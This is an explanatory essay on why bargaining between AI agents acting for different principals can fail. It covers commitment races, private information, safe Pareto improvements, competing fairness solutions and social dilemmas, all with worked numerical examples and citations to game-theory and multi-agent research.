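Rubinstein's players can't commit themselves to refusing an offer, but *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) treats such commitment as the key to bargaining. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the buyer and seller each know which prices the other would accept. At any price they discuss, at least one of them would concede more rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it. Each concedes only if they expect that the other won't.

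The buyer can escape this by betting a third party $5,000 that they won't pay more than $16,000, provided the bet is enforceable and the seller can see it. Paying $17,000 would now leave the buyer $2,000 worse off than walking away, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gets a better price by making some of their own options worse. Sending a representative has the same effect if the representative has strict orders that nobody can change in time.

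But the seller may have had the same idea and committed to $19,000. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $15,000, and that two flexible bargainers would meet halfway at $17,500. The table shows the buyer's gain in dollars, then the seller's.

| | Seller stays flexible | Seller commits to $19,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer stays flexible** | 2,500, 2,500 | 1,000, 4,000 |
| **Buyer commits to $16,000** | 4,000, 1,000 | 0, 0 |

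Committing alone raises a bargainer's gain from 2,500 to 4,000, but if both commit, the sale fails. When neither can see what the other has done, committing is worthwhile as long as the chance that the other has committed is below 60%. In one equilibrium, each commits with a 60% probability. The sale then fails 36% of the time, and each expects to gain 1,600, less than the 2,500 each would get if neither were able to commit.

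Schelling described how two people bargaining by letter could each make a binding commitment before learning of the other's. A commitment binds its author when it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Each side can try to prevent this by committing first, which gives both a reason to hurry. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, discusses such "commitment races" between AI systems or the people overseeing them.

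AI agents might be unusually good at making commitments, because an agent could hand control to a successor whose instructions outsiders can inspect. In its research agenda on bargaining, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, gives an example of how this could go wrong. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each can verify the other's move only after a delay, when they are already committed to demands that total 120%.

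Such a clash can happen without anyone choosing hardball tactics. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an early draft of the work on bargaining problems, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues compare trained systems to Schelling's house bargainers. Training gives a system a fixed way of trading off its principal's interests against other people's. Two systems with incompatible trade-offs can fail to agree even if each developer thought its own system's trade-off was fair.

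### Private information

Bargaining can also fail without commitments, because each side knows something the other doesn't. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies one seller and one buyer of a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not to the other person. In the paper's main example, the two values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

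A sale would benefit both buyer and seller whenever the buyer's value is higher, which happens half the time. If every such sale went through, the expected gain would be 1/6, counting cases with no sale as zero. But a buyer who would pay 0.9 has a reason to understate the object's value to them, and a seller has a reason to exaggerate theirs. Rules can make honesty worthwhile only if misstating one's value risks losing the sale, which means some beneficial sales must fail.

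Under one simple set of rules, the buyer and seller name prices at the same time, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. Suppose the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer. The seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a sale would have made them better off by 0.2 in total.

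Under these strategies, the two trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. They miss 7/16 of worthwhile sales, though these are the sales with the smallest gains. The expected gain is 9/64, or about 84% of the maximum possible gain of 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rules can do better in this example, provided that both people are free to stay out and nobody subsidises them. This includes complicated rules with many rounds of offers. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a broker could ask both people for their values in confidence, work out what they would have done in that equilibrium and carry out the result. Neither has a reason to lie to the broker, because a profitable lie would also have been a profitable change of strategy in the original game. So it is enough to prove that no such broker can do better.

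Ensuring that every worthwhile sale happens would require an outside subsidy of at least 1/6, as much as the entire expected gain from trade. More generally, full efficiency is impossible without a subsidy whenever the ranges of possible values overlap and every value within them has some chance of occurring. The difficulty comes from not knowing whether there is anything to gain. If everyone knew that the object was worth less than 0.5 to the seller and more than 0.5 to the buyer, a fixed price of 0.5 would always work.

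### Delay, transparency and mediation

Bargainers can avoid incompatible commitments by waiting. A buyer who first checks whether the seller has committed to $19,000 won't lose the sale by committing to $16,000. But a buyer known for waiting encourages the seller to commit first, and then gains only $1,000 instead of $4,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether language models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It also warns that training models to hold back could delay commitments that would help both sides.

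Transparency can discourage or encourage commitment. Clifton points out that a country under close watch can't secretly build a doomsday device, so its rivals are less likely to commit without knowing about it. But people also have less reason to commit if nobody can see them do it. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Throwing out the steering wheel wins the game only if the other driver sees it. Schelling noted that negotiators who fear a stalemate may agree to keep their talks secret, so that neither can stake a public reputation on refusing to concede.

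A mediator can help by proposing one agreement that both sides then expect each other to accept. A mediator can also give bargainers an excuse to back out of a commitment. Schelling observed that bargainers who want to concede need such an excuse, for example a new interpretation of their original position that makes the concession consistent with it. But a mediator can't eliminate private information. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, even an ideal broker can't achieve expected gains from trade above 9/64 without subsidizing the trade.

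Mediation may also help when the bargainers want something they can't divide. Clifton describes two countries that dispute a territory and trust the same war simulator. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each, the first country would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each country's payoff by 2. War then has an expected payoff of 4 for the first country and 2 for the second. If they let one run of the simulator decide who gets the territory, the expected payoffs rise to 6 and 4. This works only if they agree on the odds and the loser honours the result.

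### Safe Pareto improvements

Bargainers may reject even a fair compromise if they expect to win without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the example of two drivers in Chicken who each expect the other to swerve. Neither will agree to let a coin toss decide who swerves, because each thinks they would be giving up a certain win for an even chance of winning.

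A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. Agents can therefore adopt one without agreeing on a fair division or on who would have won. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Each country is better off armed whatever the other does, so by default both commissions raise armies. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

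The countries could instead instruct their commissions not to raise an army and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. They might ensure the second by tying the commissioners' pay to whether such a clash occurs. The table shows what the countries themselves receive.

| | Default, both armed | New instructions, both unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
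| **Only the first demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Since the commissions still act as if they would each lose 3 in a clash, they face the same choice as before and should make the same demands. The only difference for the countries is that a clash no longer means war. If each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4, as in the default game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know this probability to see that neither can end up worse off than before.

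Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other country giving the same ones, or it could end up unarmed against an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that both sides can see the instructions in advance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers commitments that others can verify only afterwards.

The argument also assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider these assumptions very undemanding. They are less obviously safe for a negotiator who knows that the war is no longer real, because that knowledge might make the negotiator bolder. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a similar worry about the principals, who might make higher demands from the outset because they expect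 a clash to do little damage. Others would then have a reason to refuse the arrangement.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that are computer programs and can respond to each other's code. If the programs' usual strategies would clash, they "renegotiate" to an outcome that is better for both. The paper examines whether each agent would want to take part in this renegotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that each agent prefers to take part under certain conditions, but that the proof requires assumptions about how agents that opt out would behave.

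Choosing between safe Pareto improvements can itself be a bargaining problem, because agents may disagree about which is best. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes and looked for improvements under different rules. Letting the players pay each other made improvements more common and more valuable, especially when the players first played a symbolic copy of the game and then acted on its result. Payments also tended to make the choice between improvements more contentious, since players can disagree about who should pay.

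## When principles of fairness pick different agreements

Two agents who both want a fair agreement can still fail to reach one because they may have different ideas of what is fair. This difference hardly matters in some games, such as the version of Bach or Stravinsky in which the two matching outcomes have payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3). This game is a symmetric bargaining problem, meaning that for every pair of payoffs the agents can reach, they can also reach the same pair with the roles swapped. If they use a shared coin toss to choose between the two matching outcomes, each agent's expected payoff is 2.5.

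Stastny and colleagues describe ideas of fairness as welfare functions, which are rules that score outcomes for the group as a whole. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the agents' payoffs never changes the score. The coin toss comes first, or joint first, under any impartial function that never scores the average of two equally good outcomes below the outcomes themselves. Stastny and colleagues omit this condition when they write that the coin toss is best under every impartial welfare function, so their claim is almost right. One exception is the sum of the squared payoffs, which is impartial but gives 13 to either matching outcome and only 12.5 to the coin toss, because it scores unequal payoffs above equal ones with the same total.

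### Four answers to one game

Now suppose that sharing format A is worth 4 to the first firm and 1 to the second, while sharing B is worth 2 to each:

| | Second agent uses A | Second agent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent uses A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This bargaining problem is asymmetric because the agents can reach the payoffs (4, 1) but not (1, 4). A fair coin gives the first agent 3 on average and the second 1.5, so it is no longer obvious that the coin treats them equally.

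If a shared signal leads both agents to use A with probability p and B otherwise, the first agent expects 2 + 2p and the second expects 2 − p. Raising p helps the first and hurts the second, so every value of p is Pareto-optimal. Choosing among these values requires a further principle, and economists have proposed several besides Nash's. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms leads to a different solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, surveys the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, utilitarian and egalitarian solutions.

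In the formulas below, V₁ and V₂ are the agents' payoffs, d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point (here both 0), and m₁ and m₂ are the most each could get from an agreement the other would accept (here 4 and 2).

| Welfare function | What it maximizes | Choice in this game |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | V₁ + V₂ | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ | 2, 2 |
| Nash | (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | 3, 1.5 |
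| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the smaller of (V₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) and (V₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) | 3, 1.5 |

The sum of payoffs is 4 + p, which is highest when the agents always use A. The lower payoff is 2 − p, which is highest when they always use B. The product of payoffs is (2 + 2p)(2 − p), or 4 + 2p − 2p². It is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 4.5, compared with 4 at p = 0 or p = 1. This even lottery is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because it gives each agent 75% of its best possible payoff.

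If one firm builds its agent to maximize the sum of the payoffs and the other builds its agent to maximize the lowest payoff, one agent uses A, the other uses B, and both firms get nothing. An agent built to maximize the Nash product would follow the coin and match either of the others only half the time. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, meaning that the agents select outcomes by different welfare functions, each reasonable on its own. This can happen even if neither firm is greedy. For example, the first firm's agent might be the one that favours equality, even though the firm would get 2 less from B than from A.

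Designers favour different principles. Singh and colleagues built their negotiation system around Nash's solution, while Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, argue for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when several groups of people have to share one predictive model. The two papers don't contradict each other, because their applications differ, but developers have no standard notion of fairness to adopt. They can't rely on public opinion either, since the experimental evidence on which welfare functions people prefer is inconclusive, according to Stastny and colleagues.

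### Gains compared with what?

Agents with the same principle can still assume different disagreement points. The calculations above assume that agents who don't agree will mismatch and get nothing. But they might instead fall back on the game's mixed equilibrium, in which the first agent uses A with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. They then match with probability 4/9, and their expected payoffs are 4/3 and 2/3.

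Measured from this disagreement point, the payoffs 2, 2 no longer divide the gains equally, because the first agent gains 2/3 and the second gains 4/3. Equal gains require 2 + 2p − 4/3 = 2 − p − 2/3, so p = 2/9. The payoffs are then about 2.44 and 1.78, a gain of about 1.11 each. Two egalitarian agents that start from different disagreement points will therefore aim for different lotteries.

The other three solutions stay where they were. The utilitarian solution doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so it can select an outcome that is worse for one agent than no deal. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't move because the new disagreement point favours the first agent two to one, just as their chosen outcome does. A more lopsided change would move them. If the first firm had another customer and would get 2 without a deal, while the second would get nothing, the Nash solution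 would shift to 4 and 1. The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would both be about 3.33 and 1.33.

### What each axiom requires

One way to choose between the solutions is to ask which general properties a fair rule should have. The table below covers problems with two agents who can use lotteries.

| Axiom | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimality | Yes | Weak form only | Yes | Yes |
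| Impartiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance to rescaling | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resource monotonicity | No | Yes | No | Weaker form only |

It differs in two places from Stastny and colleagues' table, which lists the egalitarian solution as fully Pareto-optimal and Kalai-Smorodinsky as fully resource monotonic. Kıbrıs's survey shows that both claims need qualifying.

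**Impartiality** means that the agents' identities don't affect the result. A rule without it can reflect bargaining power. One variant of Nash's solution raises the two agents' gains to exponents between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, then multiplies the results. Giving the first agent an exponent of 2/3 leads to 4, 1, and giving it 1/3 leads to 2, 2. Dropping impartiality therefore lets someone defend any outcome between these two.

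**Invariance to rescaling** means that changing the units of one agent's payoffs doesn't change the agreement. Together with impartiality and Pareto-optimality, it determines the solution to the format game. Doubling the second agent's payoffs turns (4, 1) and (2, 2) into (4, 2) and (2, 4), which is a symmetric game with a fair coin flip as its solution. Each agent then expects 3, which in the original units is 3 for the first agent and 1.5 for the second. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions agree here because both satisfy all three axioms.

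A party can exploit a rule that isn't invariant by exaggerating its payoffs. Under the utilitarian rule, the second firm could report its payoffs as 3 and 6 instead of 1 and 2. Format B would then appear to have the higher total, 8 against 7. The same exaggeration wouldn't change the result under the Nash product.

**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** means that removing options the agents didn't choose leaves their choice unchanged. Suppose they have agreed on payoffs of 3 and 1.5, then learn that no deal may give the first agent more than 3. The Nash solution stays the same, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about 2.57 and 1.71 because the first agent's best possible payoff has fallen from 4 to 3. Nash defended the axiom by arguing that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to rule out other bargains in advance. Critics reply that the removed options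 were relevant, since accepting 3 looks like a bigger concession when the first agent could have had 4.

Nash's proof also needs this axiom when rescaling alone can't make a game symmetric. Suppose format A gives (5, 1) and B still gives (2, 2). A larger problem could contain every deal on the straight line through those two points, from (8, 0) to (0, 2.67). Rescaling makes that problem symmetric, so its solution is the midpoint, (4, 1.33). This deal is also available in the actual game, so by the axiom it must be the solution there too. Kalai-Smorodinsky instead gives about (3.64, 1.45).

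**Resource monotonicity** means that nobody loses when the available agreements improve. The change from 4, 1 to 5, 1 is such an improvement, since it makes no option worse for anyone. Yet the second agent's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.33 under Nash and from 1.5 to 1.45 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

Kalai-Smorodinsky does guarantee individual monotonicity, which means that an agent never loses from an improvement that leaves the other agent's best possible payoff unchanged. Nash's solution lacks even this property. If the second firm raised its own payoff under format A from 1 to 1.4, the Nash product would select A outright, and that firm's expected payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1.4. Kalai-Smorodinsky would give the firms 3.25 and about 1.63, so both would benefit. The utilitarian solution can also hurt an agent when options improve. If the second firm's payoff under B rose to 3.5, the group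 would switch to B and the first firm's payoff would fall from 4 to 2.

The egalitarian solution violates **Pareto-optimality** in some games. If format A gave the two agents payoffs of 4 and 1, and format B gave them 3 and 2, the highest equal payoffs would be 2 each, which would require choosing B and discarding 1 of the first agent's 3. This outcome would still satisfy the weak form of the axiom, which only excludes outcomes that could be improved for both agents at once.

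Stastny and colleagues avoid this waste by considering only Pareto-optimal outcomes, but then the egalitarian solution is no longer fully monotonic. No rule can be both Pareto-optimal and fully monotonic in every problem. Suppose one problem has a single outcome that is best for both agents, with payoffs of 1 and 2, and another has a single best outcome with payoffs of 2 and 1. A Pareto-optimal rule must choose those outcomes. If we combine the two problems and allow lotteries, monotonicity requires that each agent get at least 2, but their payoffs can't add up to more than 3.

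Han and colleagues suggest that a designer first decide which of the axioms matter in a given application and then adopt the solution that satisfies them. This makes the choice easier to explain, but two firms can disagree about axioms as well as outcomes.

### Which disagreements are reasonable?

An agent can call almost any demand fair, so the idea of normative disagreement needs some limit on which demands count as reasonable. Stastny and colleagues illustrate such a limit with a version of Bach or Stravinsky whose two equilibria pay the agents (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both equilibria are Pareto-optimal because each agent prefers a different one. But Stastny and colleagues argue that no impartial welfare function would prefer (1, 11), which has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality.

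An impartial function must give 15, 10 the same score as 10, 15, and both agents do better under 10, 15 than under 1, 11. Any impartial function that goes up when everyone's payoff goes up must therefore rank 15, 10 above 1, 11. This test is called the Suppes-Sen principle, after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen, and Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* applies it to bargaining. A second agent that holds out for 11 can't justify doing so by appealing to a different conception of fairness.

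The same test rules out neither 4, 1 nor 2, 2. Swapping the payoffs in 4, 1 gives 1, 4, which is worse than 2, 2 for one agent and better for the other. Lotteries between 4, 1 and 2, 2 also pass the test, because putting more weight on 4, 1 raises the higher payoff and lowers the lower one. Stastny and colleagues are therefore right to treat the two cases differently.

Excluding unreasonable demands can still leave more than one answer, even in the extreme example. Once lotteries are available, the egalitarian solution moves from 15, 10 to about 10.33 each, which the agents achieve by choosing 1, 11 a third of the time and 15, 10 otherwise. The utilitarian and Nash solutions remain at 15, 10, and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives about 13.76 and 10.09. The choice between these solutions barely changes the second agent's payoff, but it could reduce the first's by almost a third.

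### Whether payoffs can be compared

The utilitarian and egalitarian solutions both require a common scale for the players' payoffs, which Nash's theory doesn't provide. His utilities represent how a person ranks options and lotteries over them, and doubling all of a person's utilities doesn't change those rankings.

If there is no common scale, the conflict between 4, 1 and 2, 2 largely disappears. The game is the symmetric game with payoffs of 4, 2 and 2, 4 written in other units, and a fair coin solves it. The verdict on 15, 10 and 1, 11 also becomes less secure, because 1, 11 would have the higher total if one unit mattered more than 14 times as much to the second agent as to the first.

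Some normative disagreement remains, because Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky can still conflict, as they do when format A's payoffs are 5 and 1. Mariotti gives a reason to prefer Nash in that case. Suppose an arbitrator believes that a true comparison between the two people exists but can't find out what it is. The arbitrator wants a rule that doesn't depend on the units and would never fail the Suppes-Sen test if the true scale became known. Mariotti proves that only Nash's solution meets both conditions.

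The format game shows how other choices fail. Suppose an arbitrator picks 2, 2 without knowing the scale, and the second agent's payoffs should be multiplied by 1.4. The chosen outcome then becomes 2, 2.8, while the coin toss would have given 3, 2.1. With the roles swapped, the coin toss gives 2.1, 3, which is better than 2, 2.8 for both agents. Kalai-Smorodinsky also fails the test in some games, despite being impartial, Pareto-optimal and invariant to rescaling. The argument is less persuasive to anyone who doubts that a true scale exists, because then the arbitrator cannot be wrong about it.

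Money gives firms an obvious common scale and can also help them agree. If the payoffs are profits and the firms can pay each other, they can use format A for a total of 5 and have the first firm pay the second 1.5, so that each gets 2.5. This outcome maximizes the total, the minimum and the product, and it is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Nash likewise argued that bargainers who value money roughly in proportion to its amount should choose the deal with the largest total and share the profit equally. The firms could still argue about the disagreement point, and many agents will bargain over things that their principals can't or won't exchange for money.

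Han and colleagues show how much the choice of scale can matter in practice. They predicted North Dakota workers' incomes from their ages, which were about ten times more informative for non-white workers than for white workers. A method that minimized the larger of the two groups' absolute shortfalls from their best possible models captured 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but left white workers with worse predictions than guessing the average. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement. Only 27% of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor in their data offered the two groups roughly similar room for improvement.

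### Choosing the principle that pays

A self-interested agent might adopt whichever principle favours it. In the format game, the first agent gets 4 under the utilitarian solution, 3 under Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky, and 2 under the egalitarian one. The second agent gets 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, so it ranks the principles in the opposite order. Suppose each agent picks either the utilitarian or the egalitarian principle, and both get nothing unless their choices match. The payoffs are then the same as in the original game, so agreeing on a principle is as hard as agreeing on a format.

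An agent's consistency is a partial test of whether it is following a principle of fairness. An agent that argues for the highest total when it stands to get 4, and for the highest minimum when it is in the other role, isn't following either principle. But its partner can notice this only over several games, and separately developed agents may meet just once.

Principals could also agree on a principle before they know which roles their agents will have. If each firm is equally likely to be in either position, it expects 2.5 from the utilitarian solution, 2.25 from the Nash solution and 2 from the egalitarian solution, so both firms should prefer the utilitarian one. Harsanyi defended utilitarianism with a similar argument. The argument is less persuasive to a firm that already knows it will usually be in the weaker position.

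Flexible agents avoid some clashes but are easy to exploit. In the early draft of their paper, Stastny and colleagues consider a procedure in which each agent lists the welfare functions it would accept, and one that appears on both lists is chosen at random. If both agents list the utilitarian and egalitarian functions, the first agent's expected payoff is 3 and the second's is 1.5. If one agent still lists both, the first can get 4 by listing only the utilitarian function, and the second can get 2 by listing only the egalitarian one. Each agent therefore gains by being less flexible than its partner, but if both list only the function they prefer, their lists have nothing in common.

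A cleverer procedure can remove the advantage of choosing a self-serving principle. Kıbrıs describes one that the economist Eric van Damme proposed in 1986. Each agent names a bargaining solution. If the two solutions conflict, neither agent may receive more than its own solution gave it, and the agents apply both solutions again to the deals that remain. Suppose format A gives the agents 5 and 1, and format B gives them 2 each. The first agent names Nash, which gives it 4, and the second names Kalai-Smorodinsky, which gives it about 1.45. After the first round of cuts, the Nash solution still gives them 4 and 1.33, because the cuts removed only deals it had not selected. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives the second agent only 1.39, then 1.36 in the next round, and the amount keeps falling towards 1.33. The second agent therefore gains nothing by naming Kalai-Smorodinsky instead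 of Nash. Van Damme showed that, for a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both agents to name Nash's.

Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that this procedure can produce outcomes that aren't Pareto-optimal, and proposed a modified version that leads to the same conclusion. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, designed another procedure that lets agents name any solution. But both agents must first accept the procedure. In the original format game, the second agent gets 2 under the egalitarian solution and 1.5 under Nash's, so it has a reason to refuse any procedure it expects to end in Nash's solution.

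## Social dilemmas: when individual incentives work against the group

Even after two firms agree on a data format and a fair way to share the costs, each may gain by breaking the agreement. If they rely on a shared service, for example, each saves money by leaving the upkeep to the other.

The standard example of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story that Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) recount in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and can prove only a minor offence. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does, but when both testify, each serves a year longer than if both had stayed silent.

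### Two definitions

Researchers call doing one's part "cooperating" and not doing it "defecting". *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), a review of experiments on groups of people, gives a strict definition of a social dilemma with two conditions. The first is that each individual gets more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, which makes defection a dominant strategy. The second is that everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. This definition never compares one individual's payoffs with another's, so it doesn't need the common scale that some principles of fairness require.

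The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache gave a wider definition, which *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) brought into machine learning. The definition uses a letter for each of the four payoffs. In the shared-service game, each firm gets the reward, R = 3, if both pay, and the punishment, P = 1, if neither does. If only one firm pays, it gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0, and the other gets the temptation payoff, T = 5.

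| Condition | In this game | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | 3 > 1 | Both paying is better than neither paying |
| R > S | 3 > 0 | Both paying is better than paying alone |
| 2R > T + S | 6 > 5 | Both paying is better than taking turns to pay |
| T > R (greed) | 5 > 3 | If the other firm pays, not paying is better |
| P > S (fear) | 1 > 0 | If the other firm doesn't pay, not paying is better |

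A game is a social dilemma in the wider sense if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and it has greed, fear or both. "Greed" and "fear" are names for differences between payoffs, not emotions, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes clear. Here greed is 2 and fear is 1.

The strict definition requires both greed and fear, because defection is dominant only if it gives a higher payoff than cooperation against both a cooperator and a defector. This excludes Chicken, which has greed without fear, and the Stag Hunt, which has fear without greed. However, the wider definition requires mutual cooperation to give a higher average payoff than taking turns cooperating, and the strict definition does not. If T were 7, two firms that took turns paying would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would each get by both paying every time. That game would be a social dilemma under Dawes's definition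 but not under that of Leibo and colleagues.

### Larger groups

The standard model for more than two agents is the public goods game. Suppose four agents have 10 units each, and every unit an agent contributes to a common fund returns 0.4 to each of the four, including the contributor. An agent that contributes a unit loses 0.6, but the group as a whole gains 0.6 because the four returns add up to 1.6. The table shows what an agent ends up with when each agent contributes either all 10 units or nothing.

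| Other agents who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

In every row, a player earns 6 more by keeping the 10 units than by contributing them, so keeping them is dominant. But if all four players keep their units, each has 10, compared with 16 if all four contribute. The game meets Dawes's two conditions whenever a contributed unit returns less than 1 to its contributor but more than 1 in total to the group.

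Adding agents can weaken the incentive to contribute. If a contributed unit still produces 1.6 in total but the group has sixteen members, the contributor gets back only 0.1. Dawes gives the example of people asked to cycle during a pollution alert. Each car adds a negligible amount of pollution, so someone who switches to a bicycle breathes almost the same air as before but gives up the convenience of driving.

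### When cooperation is a learned policy

In a payoff matrix, cooperating is a single move. In practice, maintaining a service takes many decisions, and an agent may do only part of the work. Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas to model this. In these games, agents act over many steps, and "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation.

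In the game Gathering, two agents get one point for each apple they collect, and apples grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and hitting the other agent twice removes it from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but the shooter can then collect apples without competition. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey, and both get a reward if they are close together when one of them catches it.

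To find out whether such a game is a social dilemma, a researcher does the following:

1. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam. Count policies below one threshold as cooperating and policies above a higher one as defecting. Some policies may fall in between.
2. Have cooperating and defecting policies play each other in every combination, and record the average total payoffs. These are the game's R, P, S and T.
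3. Check whether these payoffs meet the conditions in the table above.

Both games produced the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but agents learned to behave differently in them. In Gathering, they became more aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the other agent for longer. Larger neural networks, which can carry out more complex strategies, made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, because hunting together takes close coordination. A payoff matrix couldn't have predicted this difference, because it leaves out how hard each policy is to learn.

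### Why a promise isn't enough

An announcement can solve a pure coordination problem because an agent that expects to be believed wants to do what it said. But in the shared-service game, if the first firm's agent promises to pay and the second firm's agent believes it, the second does better by not paying, because it gets 5 instead of 3. The first agent has no reason to keep its promise either, whatever it expects the second to do. An agent that intended to break the promise would still make it, because it gains if the other firm pays.

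Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval*, a benchmark for language models in social dilemmas, that a shared random signal and a visible commitment to cooperate first also fail for the same reason. Each agent does better by ignoring any signal that tells it to cooperate, and if one agent commits to cooperating, the other can take advantage of it.

But talking does help people cooperate. Dawes describes an experiment he ran with two colleagues in 1977, in which groups of eight played once for real money. Everyone got $2.50 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected, but each person gained $8 by defecting, whatever the others did. In groups that could talk beforehand, 72% cooperated, compared with 31% in groups that couldn't. Some participants became tearful or wanted to leave by the back door to avoid those who had betrayed them.

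Dawes's explanation is that people care not only about their own payoffs in the experiment but also about other people's payoffs, social norms and their own conscience. These concerns may not last without support. In anonymous repeated games, people start out cooperating more than selfish agents would, but *The stability of conditional cooperation* reports that they generally cooperate less over time. An AI agent built only to maximize its principal's payoff wouldn't have these concerns, so it would need some other reason to cooperate.

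### Repeated dealings

Agents that will meet again can make cooperation worthwhile by responding to what happened in earlier rounds. The simplest such strategy, grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other agent defects and then defect forever. Suppose both firms' agents follow it and have discount factor δ, which can also represent the probability of another round.

If both agents always pay, each gets 3 per round, for a total value of

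R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

An agent that stops paying gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total value of

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Paying is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which means that

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

With a discount factor of 0.8, paying is worth 15 in total and stopping is worth 9. With a discount factor of 0.4, paying is worth 5 and stopping is worth about 5.67, so the threat isn't strong enough to keep an agent paying. The threat is credible because once one agent is going to defect forever, the other's best response is to defect too.

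Grim trigger is only one of many equilibria. Defecting in every round is another, since neither agent gains by cooperating alone. By a set of results known as the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give both firms more than the 1 they get from mutual defection. The firms could, for example, agree that the first may skip one payment in five. Repetition therefore leaves them with a bargaining problem over which arrangement to adopt.

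Cooperation is also harder to sustain if both agents know which round is the last. Nobody can later punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect what happens next, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, note that cooperation can survive if the players lack some information, such as how the other player reasons. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had older language models, including GPT-4o, play ten-round social dilemmas and found that the models shifted towards defection near the end.

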